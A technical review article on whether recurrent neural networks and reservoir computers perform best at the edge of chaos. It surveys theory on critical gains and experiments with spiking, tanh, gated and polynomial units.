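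Finite networks do have a transition to chaos, but the critical gain at which it occurs falls with the number of units, N, in proportion to 1/(ln N)^(1/α). For α = 1, going from 100 to 10,000 units roughly halves the critical gain, so a gain that suits a small network may make a large one chaotic. Xie and colleagues derived this formula by redrawing the weights at every step. When they simulated linearised networks with fixed weights, each network still had a sharp transition, but the gain at which it occurred varied considerably between random draws, especially in small networks. Averaging over many networks therefore makes the transition look gradual, although it is sharp in each one.

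Heavy tails also widen the edge. In simulations of networks with 1,000 to 10,000 units, the largest exponent rose more slowly with the gain than in Gaussian networks and stayed near zero over a wider range of gains, which would make the gain easier to choose. However, fewer directions take part in the slow dynamics. The Lyapunov dimension (roughly the number of leading exponents one can add before their sum turns negative) was lower near the edge, and the activity varied along fewer independent directions. Xie and colleagues infer that heavy-tailed networks need more units for the same memory, and that they suit tasks that require only a few slow variables, such as a choice between two options. They did not test this on any task, and their networks were untrained. They also calculated each exponent from only the last 100 steps of a run, so the exact width of the edge is uncertain.

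### What the theory can establish

For networks with random weights and simple input, the theory predicts how long a signal survives, how fast a small disturbance to the state grows, and whether, before training, gradients can span a given delay. It can't predict generalisation, because the memory formulas average over an endless stream of random input, with no separate training and test data. Schuecker and colleagues argue that generalisation requires long-run stability, because a chaotic network would amplify small variations in the input without bound. Their argument is a reason to avoid chaos, but not to prefer a network near the edge over a far more stable one. The simplest experiments on real tasks keep the recurrent weights random and vary only their strength.

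## Experiments that change only the strength of the recurrent weights

In the standard experiment, the experimenter multiplies a random weight matrix by a gain and runs the network on training inputs. The experimenter then fits a linear readout to the recorded states and measures its error on new inputs. Repeating this at many gains gives a curve of test error against gain. The data and the fitting method are the same at every gain, so any systematic change in error must come from the gain.

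The readout usually comes from ridge regression, which minimises the squared training error plus a penalty on large readout weights. Without the penalty, very large weights can fit the training data by amplifying tiny differences between states, and those differences may not recur in new data.

In these experiments, test performance peaks near the edge of chaos. Where researchers measured the exponent precisely, the peak is slightly on the stable side. Some researchers also recorded the training error, which shows how generalisation itself changes with the gain.

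### Early results

Bertschinger and Natschläger (2004), in *Real-Time Computation at the Edge of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks*, fed a random stream of input bits to networks of on-off units. According to Legenstein and Maass (2005), in *What makes a dynamical system computationally powerful?*, each unit received signals from K randomly chosen others (K was 4 in a network of 250 units) and switched to 1 or −1 depending on the sign of the weighted sum of those signals plus the input. The weights had a mean of zero, and the experimenters changed their variance.

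On-off units have no slope, so one can't compute a Jacobian for them. Bertschinger and Natschläger instead considered two copies of the network that differ in a single unit. That unit sends signals to K others on average. If each of those changes its output with probability p, one difference becomes Kp differences on average at the next step, and the edge of chaos is at p = 1/K. Kp is like a branching ratio, except that it counts differences between the two copies rather than active units.

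The task was to report, for various delays, whether an odd number of three consecutive past bits had been high. A linear readout can't compute this from the bits alone, because flipping any one bit reverses the answer, whatever the other two are. The network therefore has to store the bits and combine them nonlinearly. Performance on test data, summed over delays, was highest near the critical line. Bertschinger and Natschläger concluded that such networks can perform complex computations on time series only near that line. This conclusion depends on the choice of task, since reporting just the latest bit would hardly require the recurrent weights.

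A companion paper by Natschläger, Bertschinger and Legenstein, *At the Edge of Chaos*, found the same for 50 random logical functions of the last five bits. In another of its experiments, each unit scaled its own weights up slightly when its estimated flip probability was below 1/K, and down when it was above. Networks that started far inside the ordered or the chaotic regime moved to the critical line, and their parity scores rose to the level of networks that had started there. For this task, then, moving networks to the critical line was a workable substitute for searching for the best gain, even though the rule uses no information about the target outputs.

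Boedecker, Obst and colleagues (2011), in *Information processing in echo state networks at the edge of chaos*, used echo state networks with 150 tanh units. They varied the gain from about 0.4 to 3.9, in steps of about 5 per cent near the edge, and drew 50 networks at each value. To measure the Lyapunov exponent, they displaced one unit by 10^−12, recorded how much the difference between the disturbed and undisturbed networks grew in one step, rescaled it to its original size and repeated this 1,000 times.

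One task was to recall random inputs from up to 300 steps earlier. Memory varied a lot between networks but generally rose as the exponent approached zero, peaked very close to zero and then fell rapidly. The other task, NARMA-30, was to imitate a system whose output depends on its own last 30 outputs and on the product of the current input and the input 29 steps earlier. They measured the error relative to the spread of the target, so always guessing the average gives an error of 1.

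The error on NARMA-30 was about 0.8 for exponents between −0.9 and −0.4, and fell to its lowest value, 0.41, at −0.081. The task's long delay probably explains most of this improvement. After 29 steps, a small disturbance shrinks to about a hundred-thousandth of its original size at an exponent of −0.4, compared with about a tenth at −0.081.

The error rose steeply as the exponent got closer to zero. It reached 142 at an exponent of −0.011, where the network is still stable by this measure, and then settled at about 2. Tuning these networks to bring the exponent as close to zero as possible could therefore have produced one of the worst networks in the experiment. The readout may have contributed to the error, since Boedecker and colleagues fitted it without penalising large weights.

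To explain the peak, Boedecker and colleagues measured how well a unit's past predicts its next state, and how much another unit's state improves that prediction. Both quantities were barely measurable at exponents below −0.2, rose sharply around zero, and had fallen again once the exponent reached about +0.05. This supports Langton's idea that systems store and transfer the most information near the edge. But the measures do not separate the information a task needs from the rest, so they can't explain why a readout would do well on new data.

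### Separating inputs but not their noisy versions

Legenstein and Maass (2007), in *Edge of chaos and prediction of computational performance for neural circuit models*, addressed generalisation directly. They simulated circuits of 540 spiking neurons, each of which accumulates input until it reaches a threshold and then emits a brief pulse. The readout received a smoothed record of these pulses. They varied the strength of the connections and their spatial range, which also affects the number of connections, and drew 20 random circuits for each of the 90 combinations.

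The task used 80 templates, each with four 200-millisecond trains of randomly timed pulses. A random rule split the templates evenly into two classes. The circuits received only noisy versions of the templates, in which every pulse had moved by about 10 milliseconds. The readout learned from 2,000 of these versions and then classified 500 new ones. Good performance therefore required generalising to new samples of the same kind and withstanding disturbances to the input.

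Legenstein and Maass located the edge of chaos by delaying a single input pulse by half a millisecond and measuring how much this changed the circuit's state 1.5 seconds later. On the map of the 90 combinations, the line where the exponent was zero ran through the region of best test performance. The average firing rate did not identify that region, which makes it less likely that the edge only appeared to matter because circuits near it had a suitable level of activity.

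Even so, Legenstein and Maass considered the edge an unsatisfactory predictor. It is a line on a two-dimensional map, so it can't show how far the region of good performance extends on either side. It also doesn't explain why one circuit works and another doesn't. Different kinds of task can have different best regions on the map, and the edge can mark at most one of them.

They proposed two measurements to replace it. Both involve feeding a set of inputs to the circuit, recording the final state for each, and counting how many of these states are linearly independent. This count is the rank of the matrix whose columns are the states.

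- The separation rank uses clearly different inputs, in this case 500 templates. If all the states are independent, a linear readout can assign any output to any input. If the rank is only r, the readout can choose r outputs freely and the rest follow from them. A high value is therefore desirable. Legenstein and Maass call this property kernel quality.
- The noise rank uses many noisy versions of a few inputs, in this case 125 versions of each of four templates. A low value is desirable here, because the readout should have little freedom to give versions of the same template different outputs.

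Suppose two templates, A and B, each have three noisy versions. In an ideal network, every version of A leads to the state (1, 0) and every version of B to (0, 1). The noise rank is 2, and a readout trained on one version of each template classifies the others correctly. In a network that gives all six versions linearly independent states, the noise rank is 6. A readout can then reproduce any labels for the six, even random ones, so a perfect training score doesn't show whether it would classify a seventh version correctly.

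A theorem about the VC dimension connects the noise rank to generalisation. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that a learning system can divide into two classes in every possible way. If it is much smaller than the number of training examples, the error on new examples from the same source is unlikely to be much higher than the training error. Legenstein and Maass proved that, for a fixed circuit with a linear readout and a finite set of possible inputs, the VC dimension is either r or r + 1, where r is the rank of the circuit's states for those inputs.

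The lower bound holds because a linear readout can label r independent states in any way. The upper bound holds because any r + 2 points in an r-dimensional space can be divided into two groups that no flat boundary separates. With r = 1, for example, the points lie on a line, and no single threshold separates the middle one of three from the outer two.

The measurements explained why performance was worse on either side of the best region. Circuits with weak, short-range connections had a low separation rank, about 200 of a possible 500, partly because only about 100 of the 540 neurons fired in response to a typical template. Circuits with strong, long-range connections separated the templates well but also had a high noise rank. As the circuits became more chaotic, the gap between test error and training error grew, and the noise rank was a good predictor of where this happened. The separation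 rank minus the noise rank predicted the region of best performance.

Legenstein and Maass know of no theoretical reason for subtracting one rank from the other, so the formula's success is an empirical result. They also point out that the ranks are usable in a noisy circuit because a neuron that stays below its threshold contributes exactly zero, however its voltage fluctuates. Tanh units have no such threshold, so almost any set of states in a noisy tanh network would be strictly linearly independent, and the measured rank would depend on how small a difference one chose to ignore.

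Coarser measurement can also help in spiking circuits. When Legenstein and Maass rounded every component of the state to one of 11 values, test performance improved slightly in the most active circuits, mainly because the readouts generalised better.

The ranks' main advantage over the Lyapunov exponent is that the experimenter can choose what counts as noise. In another experiment, the circuits had to classify inputs by their firing rates, so the exact timing of the pulses was irrelevant. Legenstein and Maass measured the noise rank using different pulse trains with the same rates, and the rank difference again predicted the best settings quite well.

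### The critical gain of gated networks

The networks discussed so far have no gates, but many recurrent networks in practical use do. In *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, Fioratti, Marcaccioli and Casola (2026) derived a formula for the gain at which gated networks become chaotic. The formula covers the two most common designs, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU).

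Without input, and close to the all-zero state, both follow the same rule:

h_i(t+1) ≈ M_i h_i(t) + g L_i Σ_j U_ij R_j h_j(t)

Here h_i is the state of unit i, g is the gain and U is a random matrix whose entries have variance 1/N. The factors M, L and R come from the gates and lie between 0 and 1. M_i is the fraction of its old state that unit i keeps, L_i is the fraction of the new signal that it lets in, and R_j is the fraction of unit j's state that the other units receive. When the states are close to zero, each gate equals 1/(1 + e^(−b)), where b is its bias.

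The all-zero state becomes unstable at the critical gain

g_c = [ (1/N) Σ_i ( L_i R_i / (1 − M_i) )² ]^(−1/2)

The term 1 − M_i appears because a unit that keeps a fraction M_i of its state at each step accumulates its input. Under a constant signal, its state builds up to 1/(1 − M_i) times the amount it lets in per step. The ratio L_i R_i/(1 − M_i) is the factor by which the gates strengthen or weaken slow feedback through unit i. The network reaches the edge when g times the root mean square of these factors equals 1. In the standard network without gates, M_i is 0 and L_i and R_i are both 1, so the edge is at the familiar critical gain of 1.

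If all biases are zero, every gate is half open. Then M, L and R all equal 1/2, the ratio is (1/2 × 1/2)/(1/2) = 1/2, and the critical gain is 2. The same value follows from the eigenvalues of the linearised update, (1/2)I + (g/4)U, where I is the identity matrix. The eigenvalues of U fill a disc of radius 1 around zero, so those of the update fill a disc of radius g/4 around 1/2. This disc touches the unit circle when 1/2 + g/4 = 1, which gives g = 2. Fioratti and colleagues computed the largest Lyapunov exponent for LSTMs and GRUs without input and found that it crossed zero at a gain of about 2 in both.

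Biases can shift the edge of chaos substantially. If all the LSTM's forget gates, which set M, have a bias of 1 instead of 0, M rises to 0.73, the ratio becomes 0.25/0.27, or about 0.93, and the critical gain drops to about 1.08. A gain of 2, which was exactly critical with a bias of 0, now puts the network far into the chaotic regime.

In other cases the effects of the biases cancel out. Chrono initialisation, a popular scheme, gives each LSTM unit its own time constant τ by setting M to 1 − 1/τ and L to 1/τ. L/(1 − M) is then 1 for every unit, so the critical gain doesn't depend on the time constants. It is again 2 if the output gates have zero bias. The same cancellation happens in every GRU, because a single gate sets both M and L.

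The formula assumes that the network receives no input, that all gates use the same gain and that no bias enters the new signal, because a bias there would move the resting state away from zero. Fioratti and colleagues checked numerically, for several distributions of the biases, whether chaos begins when the zero state becomes unstable. The agreement was very good, but they don't prove that the two always coincide.

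### Training error and test error part at the edge

Fioratti and colleagues then used LSTMs with fixed random weights to predict the Mackey–Glass series, a standard test for reservoir computers. They generated it with the equation

u(t+1) = 0.9 u(t) + 0.2 u(t−25) / (1 + u(t−25)^10)

With these numbers the series is chaotic, and each value depends on the one 25 steps before the current value, so the network needs both memory and nonlinearity. The readout was a ridge regression on the network's state.

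With zero biases, test error was lowest at a gain slightly above the critical value of 2 for every network size tested. Training error kept falling as the gain rose and approached zero in the chaotic regime. Choosing the gain by training error would therefore have led to a chaotic network that fitted the training data almost perfectly but predicted new data badly. Legenstein and Maass had found the same growing gap between training and test error in spiking circuits. Finding it in such different networks suggests that it is a general effect of chaos on a linear readout.

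Fioratti and colleagues attribute the small shift in the best gain to the input, which moves the edge to higher gains. When they weakened the input, the best gain moved closer to 2, and accuracy improved at first, then worsened. They did not study this systematically. Their result fits the mean-field prediction that memory peaks between the critical gain without input and the critical gain with it. But they report no exponent for the driven networks, so it's unclear whether the best networks were on the stable side of their actual edge.

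They also repeated the experiment with 2,000 units and random biases of varying spread, and the best gain followed the formula's prediction as the critical gain changed. This is better evidence for the edge than a single curve, because a gain that suited the task by coincidence would not have changed with the critical gain. However, they rescaled the accuracies separately for each spread, so the result shows which gain was best but not how much accuracy other gains would lose.

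### Separation and smoothness in a driven tanh network

Roig, Muñoz and Morales (2026), in *Driven criticality links universal computation and optimal representations*, measured the exponent while the network was receiving its input. The network had 2,000 tanh units, and the input was a weak signal from the Lorenz system, a textbook example of chaos. At each gain they trained linear readouts to predict the next input, recall an earlier one and compute an average that gives recent inputs more weight. They judged each readout by its largest error on any test sequence, which is stricter than using the average error. On all three tasks this error was lowest when the exponent was just below zero.

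They explain this with a condition called neighbourhood separation. For any two different input sequences, the states produced by sequences similar enough to the first must not overlap with those produced by sequences similar enough to the second. Sequences count as similar if their recent inputs are close, even if their older inputs differ more. Earlier work had proved that, in continuous-time networks, a polynomial readout can approximate any continuous function of the input sequence as closely as desired if and only if this condition holds. Roig and colleagues extended the proof to discrete time.

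A simulation can only test an approximate version of the theorem. The measure used was the distance between the centres of two neighbouring groups' clouds of states, minus the radii of both clouds. A positive result means that the clouds are separate. The average of the positive results was close to zero in strongly stable networks, peaked at Lyapunov exponents just below zero and collapsed again in unstable networks. The theorem doesn't involve the Lyapunov exponent, so the link between the exponent and separation rests on these simulations and an informal argument about each regime.

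Roig and colleagues also ranked the independent directions of the network's state space by how much the states vary along them. The variance along the n-th direction fell roughly as n^(−μ). If μ is small, many directions carry enough variance for the readout to use. But if it is too small, the map from inputs to states is no longer smooth, and nearly identical inputs can lead to very different states. According to Stringer and colleagues, a smooth map requires μ to be at least 1 + 2/d, where d is the dimension of the set of inputs. For the Lorenz system, whose states lie on a set of slightly more than two dimensions, this bound is about 1.95.

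The measured μ came close to 1.95 at the gains where separation and test performance were best. At low gains, the network's states largely copied the shape of the Lorenz system's path and used few directions. The best network therefore used about as many directions as it could while remaining smooth. This could be a coincidence, since only one type of input was tested. Inputs with a different dimension would have a different bound, so testing them could show whether μ at the best gains shifts with the bound. Roig and colleagues present their main results for one representative random network, so the exact gain at which performance peaks may differ between random networks.

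### Why error rises on both sides of the peak

Below the best gain, the network loses information about past inputs too fast. At zero gain, its state depends only on the latest input, and with weak recurrent weights it in effect depends on only the last few. Recurrence also lets the network combine inputs from different times, so weak recurrence gives the readout few useful combinations. Training and test error are both high because the state lacks the information that the readout needs.

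When the gain is above its best value, the state contains too much information. In a chaotic network with an exponent of +0.05, a difference of one part in a million grows to full size in about 280 steps, so the state depends on details of the distant past that are irrelevant to the task. These details act like noise for the readout, but they also give every training example a distinctive state. The readout can use these differences between states to fit the training outputs, which lowers training error. Test error rises because the irrelevant details are different in new data.

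At very high gains, most units are also saturated and hardly respond to the input.

Three groups used similar measures of the balance between forgetting and chaos. Bertschinger and Natschläger measured the distance between the states that different inputs produced, then subtracted the distance between the states that different starting points produced under the same input. Both distances are small in ordered networks and large in chaotic ones, and their difference peaked at the critical line. Legenstein and Maass subtracted the rank for noisy versions of inputs from the rank for different inputs, and Roig and colleagues subtracted the radii of the clouds from the distance between them. In each case, the network should keep states similar except where the task requires a distinction. Moderate instability separates states and strong stability keeps them together, so a compromise near the edge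 is plausible, but the argument doesn't imply that the best compromise lies exactly at an exponent of zero.

### Limits of the design

The experiments agree well, considering that they did not all measure the same boundary.

| Experiment | Boundary | Best test performance |
|---|---|---|
| Bertschinger and Natschläger | one changed unit changes one other on average, with input | near the boundary |
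| Boedecker and colleagues | exponent 0, with input | −0.081 for NARMA-30, closer to 0 for memory |
| Legenstein and Maass | exponent 0, with input | in a region that the boundary crosses |
| Fioratti and colleagues | zero state becomes unstable, without input | slightly above the critical gain |
| Roig and colleagues | exponent 0, with input | just below 0 |

Varying only the gain shows that the gain affects performance, but not that it does so through the exponent. Raising the gain also makes the units more active, pushes them onto the flatter parts of their curves and changes how much the network's past affects it relative to the current input. Any of these could determine the best gain. Experiments that vary two parameters at once give better evidence because the boundary is then a line, and good performance must follow that line to support the explanation. Performance did follow the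 line in the experiments with on-off units, with spiking neurons and with random biases in LSTMs.

The range of tasks is narrow. Parity, NARMA-30 and delayed recall all require memory of specific past inputs, which networks far from the edge cannot provide. The two most recent experiments used chaotic series produced by short equations, with no measurement noise described. The units were also similar, and three of the five experiments used tanh. Jalan and colleagues report that Carroll has found reservoirs that perform best away from the edge. The agreement among the experiments may therefore partly reflect the choice of tasks and units.

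All the test data were of the same kind as the training data: new random bits from the same source, new noisy versions of the same templates or new stretches of the same series. These experiments therefore support the edge as a guide to the least demanding kind of generalisation. None trained a readout on short sequences and tested it on much longer ones, or changed the Lorenz equations between training and testing. Legenstein and Maass tested robustness to input noise, but nobody tested robustness to disturbed weights.

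The practical benefit is also smaller than the clear peaks suggest. An experimenter who has drawn the curve has already trained a readout at every gain and can simply choose the gain with the lowest error on held-out data. This takes one linear regression per gain and automatically accounts for the task, the input and the penalty on the readout. Measuring the exponent also requires running the network, and it does not settle whether to aim for −0.08 or −0.01. In Boedecker and colleagues' experiment, that was the difference between the best network and one of the worst. A formula like that of Fioratti and colleagues has a clearer use, because it needs only the biases and gives a sensible centre for the search before anyone runs the network.

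## Experiments that also change the task, the units or the readout

When experimenters change only the gain, test performance usually peaks near the edge of chaos. Most of those experiments combined tasks that need a long memory with a readout that draws on the whole network. With other tasks, units or readouts, the peak moves, and in some cases performance has a wide plateau instead.

### One reservoir, two tasks

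Carroll (2020), in *Do Reservoir Computers Work Best at the Edge of Chaos?*, built reservoirs of 100 units that respond as a cubic polynomial instead of a tanh. The state r_i of unit i changes at the rate

dr_i/dt = α [p₁r_i + p₂r_i² + p₃r_i³ + Σ_j A_ij r_j + W_i s(t)]

where s is the input, A is a random matrix and α sets the overall speed. The input was the x coordinate of the Lorenz system, and the readout had to reproduce the z coordinate. A polynomial has no upper limit, so such a reservoir doesn't turn chaotic when it loses stability. Its variables run off to infinity, and Carroll therefore prefers the term "edge of stability". This can happen while the largest Lyapunov exponent is still negative, because a brief spell of growing disturbances can push the state so far out that it never returns.

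Carroll moved the reservoir towards instability by raising p₁, with two choices of the other parameters. In one, with a spectral radius of 0.29, test error was lowest just before the edge. In the other, with a spectral radius of 2.79, test error reached its minimum earlier, then rose as the reservoir approached the edge.

The difference depends on how fast the reservoir forgets compared with the Lorenz system. For the reservoir to reproduce z, its state should be a smooth function of the Lorenz system's current state. The echo state property doesn't guarantee this, because two input histories that end in almost the same Lorenz state may leave the reservoir in different states.

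The Lorenz system's Lyapunov exponents are about 0.91, 0 and −14.6 per unit of time, so some differences between two Lorenz states shrink at a rate of 14.6. If the slowest disturbances in the reservoir shrink at a rate of only 5, the effect of such a difference remains in the reservoir long after the difference has vanished from the Lorenz system. Nearly identical Lorenz states then correspond to clearly different reservoir states, and it is hard for the readout to produce the same z from both.

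The Lyapunov dimension rises when the two sets of exponents overlap in this way. For the Lorenz system alone it is 2 + 0.91/14.6, or 2.06. Adding a reservoir exponent of −5 raises it to 2 + 0.91/5, or 2.18, and adding one of −1 raises it to 2.91. In Carroll's simulations, the dimension hardly changed when the spectral radius was 0.29 but rose considerably when it was 2.79. A statistical test for a continuous function between the two systems gave matching results. Carroll's *Dimension of Reservoir Computers* (2019) had already linked a higher spectral radius to a higher dimension and a higher test error.

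Carroll's other example, a discrete-time polynomial reservoir, has no such overlap. It receives one variable of a three-variable chaotic map and has to reproduce another. The evidence for a continuous function became stronger towards the edge, but the test error was lowest well before it. As the exponent rose towards zero, the reservoir responded more slowly, and its signals lost the high frequencies that the target contains. In the map's equations, the target is the fractional part of the input from two steps earlier, so a slow response is probably a handicap because longer memory only mixes in values that the readout doesn't need.

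When Carroll gave the same reservoir the Lorenz task, the error fell all the way to the edge. The signals again lost high frequencies, but their mismatch with the target was smaller. Carroll also measured the entropy of the reservoir's signals, which rises as their patterns become more varied. Entropy was highest at the edge even when performance peaked elsewhere, so performance must depend on more than how varied the signals are.

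Carroll found these parameters by searching at random for reservoirs of both kinds. The examples therefore show that a reservoir can work best away from the edge, but not how common this is. They also all use the same random pattern of connections and the same input weights.

### How often the edge is best

An earlier study, *Mutual Information and the Edge of Chaos in Reservoir Computers* (2019), gives a better idea of how often this happens. Carroll drew 6,000 random settings for each of four types of unit and again used the Lorenz task. The lowest errors came close to the point of instability with tanh units and with "leaky" tanh units, which keep part of their old state, but further from it with polynomial units and a continuous-time version of the leaky units.

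Some of the largest errors also occurred near the edge, even with tanh units. Carroll concludes that, for some types of unit, being near the edge is necessary but not sufficient for the best performance. This fits Boedecker and colleagues' result on NARMA-30, where the best networks and some of the worst were close to the edge. Carroll also points out that nobody has defined how close to zero an exponent must be to count as the edge. Without such a definition the rule is hard to refute, because the edge could be made wide enough to include almost any optimum.

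Tanh is probably the most common unit in reservoir computing, and Carroll thinks this explains why the rule is popular. But ordinary tanh networks can also do well far from the edge if the task is easy. In *Organizational Regularities in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Metzner, Schilling and colleagues (2025) gave networks of 50 tanh units one of two brief inputs, and the readout had to respond to each with a fixed two-step sequence. Accuracy was close to its maximum throughout the regime in which activity dies down without input and dropped considerably in the chaotic regime, so there is little reason to approach the edge for this task. According to *Illuminating the Black Box of Reservoir Computing* (2025), even "calm" reservoirs with very weak nonlinearity could separate the classes in synthetic classification tasks.

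A large network can also make up for weak recurrence. *Reservoir computing with large valid prediction time for the Lorenz system* (2025) measured how long forecasts of the Lorenz system stay accurate for many combinations of network size and spectral radius. Two values of the spectral radius were good for a given size. One was close to zero and worked well in reservoirs of more than about 300 units. The other was larger, increased with network size and, on the study's interpretation, lay at the edge of chaos.

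Roig and colleagues, by contrast, found a single narrow optimum at an exponent just below zero with input from the same Lorenz system. Input strength may explain part of the difference. They scaled the input by 0.01, and tanh is almost exactly linear for inputs that small, so their network could do little nonlinear processing without strong recurrence. Stronger input makes the units themselves respond nonlinearly, and if the network also receives all three Lorenz coordinates, the current input already determines what comes next.

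### Short and long memory on the same chip

Cramer, Stöckel and colleagues (2020), in *Control of criticality and computation in spiking neuromorphic networks with plasticity*, systematically varied the difficulty of the task. They used a chip with 32 electronic circuits that behave like spiking neurons. Each neuron has 32 incoming connections, and they chose how many of these carry outside input, with the rest coming from other neurons on the chip. A learning rule keeps every neuron firing at about 20 pulses per second, so it strengthens the recurrent connections when outside input is scarce. The amount of input therefore sets how far the network is from criticality. Criticality here means a branching ratio of 1, not the onset of chaos.

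The branching ratio m stayed below 1 but approached it as the input became weaker. Cramer and colleagues checked this estimate by directly measuring how long the network's activity stayed correlated with its past. The measured times had a correlation of 0.998 with the time constant −1/ln m.

The network received a stream of random bits, and a linear classifier used 16 of its neurons to report either the sum of the last n bits or their parity. The best setting depended on the task:

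- For the sum of 5 bits, networks far from criticality did best.
- For the sum of 25 bits, networks near criticality did best.
- For the parity of 5 bits, the best networks were closer to criticality than for the sum of 5 bits. Parity needs the same memory but is fully nonlinear.

Cramer and colleagues also reduced the number of neurons available to the classifier from 8 to 4. This increased the benefit of criticality for the parity task but not for the sum task.

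They also measured how much information a single neuron's activity contains about past inputs. Far from criticality, the activity contained a lot of information about the most recent input, but this faded within about 20 milliseconds. Near criticality, the information lasted about 60 milliseconds but was less reliable at each delay. The total information over all delays hardly changed, so moving towards criticality spread a similar amount of memory over a longer period. This longer memory suits the task of summing 25 bits, but when the task is to sum only 5, information about older bits is useless and interferes with information about the recent ones.

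General measures of capacity did not show this. Neurons stored the most information about their own past, and passed the most to one another, near criticality. The memory shared by pairs of neurons rose almost 100-fold. These measures count all information, whether or not it is useful for the task. *Sector-Ring Linear Reservoirs* (2026) also cites evidence that a reservoir's total information-processing capacity correlates only weakly with its performance on a task.

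Networks with fewer input connections are closer to criticality, but they also receive less of each new bit. This confound could explain part of their poor performance on the 5-bit sum. Cramer and colleagues obtained the same pattern by changing the rate of the input pulses, but that also changes how much input the network receives. A cleaner test would strengthen the recurrent connections and leave the input unchanged.

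Still, the experiment shows that one network can serve different tasks if its operating point can change. The critical state was better for computing the parity of 15 bits, and the state with more input was better for the parity of 5. When the experimenters increased the input to a critical network, it settled into its new state after about 50 weight updates. Returning to the critical state took about 500.

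### A readout that has little time

A network near criticality reacts strongly to a small change in its input, but its activity also fluctuates strongly and slowly. Whether the stronger reaction helps depends on how long the readout can average the activity. Azizpour, Priesemann and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off in *Finite integration time can shift optimal sensitivity away from criticality*, using a simulated network of 10,000 on-off neurons without inhibition. Each neuron receives connections from about 100 others. Every neuron's incoming weights add up to the same number m, which is the spectral radius and, as long as activity is low, the branching ratio.

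In the network Azizpour and colleagues studied, a random fifth of the neurons receives external pulses at a rate h. A readout adds up the activity of another random fifth, with older activity fading over a time T. The task is to estimate h from the readout. They treated two input rates as distinguishable if an ideal observer would confuse them at most 10 per cent of the time, and counted how many distinguishable rates fit between no input and saturation.

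For every finite T, this number was highest at some m below 1, and the best m moved closer to 1 as T grew. The range between the weakest and the strongest distinguishable input behaved similarly but peaked at a different m. The networks' time constants at the best settings were roughly 10 to 100 steps, which corresponds to m between about 0.90 and 0.99.

A simplified calculation shows where the optimum comes from. If saturation is ignored, the number of active neurons settles at h/(1 − m), where h is now the number of neurons that the input activates per step. A small change in h therefore has an effect 1/(1 − m) times as large, which favours values of m near 1. But every activation is partly random and has lasting consequences. If the readout averages over T steps, and T is much longer than the network's time constant, the average fluctuates with a variance of about h/[(1 − m)³T]. The readout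 adds noise of its own with variance σ². Dividing the total variance by the square of the sensitivity gives the squared error in the estimate of h:

(1 − m)²σ² + h/[(1 − m)T]

As m approaches 1, the readout's own noise contributes less to the error and the network's fluctuations contribute more. The error is smallest when (1 − m)³ = h/(2σ²T). With h = 1, σ = 10 and T = 1,000, the best m is 0.983. Averaging eight times as long moves the best m to 0.991, half as far from criticality, and it would reach 1 only with an infinitely long average.

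Most reservoir computers use a readout with no memory, which is a reason to keep a noisy network further from the edge. Azizpour and colleagues suggest that a leaky readout, which averages over time, would allow the reservoir to operate closer to the edge. They caution that the optimum could lie on the other side of the edge in other systems. They note that Toyoizumi and Abbott found that, in networks that become chaotic, the chaotic side can be better when there is noise.

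### Units for which the gain doesn't matter

All these results assume that experimenters can move a network relative to the edge. With some units the gain can't do this. Nicola (2025), in *The Coupling Strength Is a Scale Parameter in Threshold Power-Law Reservoirs*, studied units that are silent when their summed input z is negative and otherwise have the output z^k. The network follows

dz/dt = −z + g ω f(z)

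where ω is a random matrix, g is the gain and f is the power law. If one measures the state in new units, y = g^(1/(k−1)) z, then g drops out and the equation becomes dy/dt = −y + ω f(y). With k = 1/2, for instance, doubling the gain makes every z four times as large and every output twice as large, but the pattern of activity is unchanged. If the network is chaotic at one positive gain, it is chaotic at all of them.

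A tanh network has no such symmetry, because a higher gain pushes its units onto flatter parts of the tanh curve. The rescaling also fails for the rectified linear units common in deep learning (k = 1), because the exponent 1/(k − 1) is undefined.

Nicola applied the same argument to trained networks, in which the readout's output feeds back into the reservoir. If a network achieves some test error at one gain, rescaling its readout and feedback weights gives exactly the same error at any other positive gain. When the power k is 1/2, for example, doubling the gain requires halving the readout weights and quadrupling the feedback weights. In simulations, such networks learned to produce sums of oscillations and to imitate the Rössler system, another textbook example of chaos. Training worked for powers below 1, but powers above 1 made the network's activity grow without bound or die out.

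The theorem guarantees that a good solution exists at every gain, but not that training will find it. Nicola notes that training may fail at a very small gain unless the learning method scales the weights to match. A penalty on large readout weights would also differ between the rescaled solutions. The networks also receive no outside input. With an input of fixed strength, changing the gain would change the balance between input and recurrence.

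Rescaling leaves the exponent unchanged, so Nicola's networks never move relative to the edge of chaos. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether the exponent matters, but it does show that turning up the gain is not a general way to find the edge.

### A boundary without chaos

Networks with structured connections may perform best near a boundary other than the edge of chaos. In *Cell-type-specific modularity in E/I networks shapes dynamical regimes and computational capabilities*, Giannakakis, Buendía and colleagues (2026) divided reservoirs into modules of excitatory and inhibitory neurons. They varied how strongly neurons of each type favoured connections within their own module, while keeping excitation and inhibition equal on average.

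If the excitatory connections are sufficiently more clustered than the inhibitory ones, the weight matrix has one eigenvalue far outside the disc formed by the others. As the weights grow, this eigenvalue causes the first instability, and the network acquires two stable states instead of becoming chaotic. A single tanh unit also acquires two stable states when its recurrent weight exceeds 1. The units here have a maximum slope of 1/4, so the network changes when its largest eigenvalue reaches 4. Without the extra clustering of excitation, the eigenvalues in the disc become unstable together, and theory predicts chaos from a value of about 10.6.

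Giannakakis and colleagues trained readouts to forecast the Lorenz system and three other chaotic systems, then fed the predictions back as input. The best networks had two stable states and lay near the boundary where the second state appears, not near the edge of chaos. Networks also performed well across a broad region before the onset of chaos, with no pronounced peak, but chaotic networks did badly.

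These results support a looser version of the rule, in which some boundary of stability is favourable, but they don't support using the sign of the exponent to find that boundary. When one stable state gives way to two, the exponent rises to zero and becomes negative again without turning positive, as it would in chaos. The exact location of the optimum is also uncertain, because Giannakakis and colleagues calculated the boundaries for infinitely large networks without input and compared them with small networks that receive input. The apparent boundary moved when they used smaller networks or used one network to forecast several systems at once.

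Modules can also make the choice of gain less critical. Strong modularity kept accuracy high in Metzner and colleagues' 50-unit networks across almost all the weights and levels of excitation and inhibition they tested, including weights that would otherwise have produced chaos.

### What remains of the case for the edge

One fair objection is that some of the counterexamples to the rule use unusual units. Carroll's polynomials grow without bound where tanh would saturate, and Nicola's power-law units don't saturate at all. In Carroll's random search, tanh units followed the rule most closely. Carroll replies that analogue hardware reservoirs may not have tanh-like units, so a rule for them has to hold for other units too. The objection doesn't apply to Metzner and colleagues' tanh networks, or to the simple sums in Cramer and colleagues' experiment, which used the same network for every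 task.

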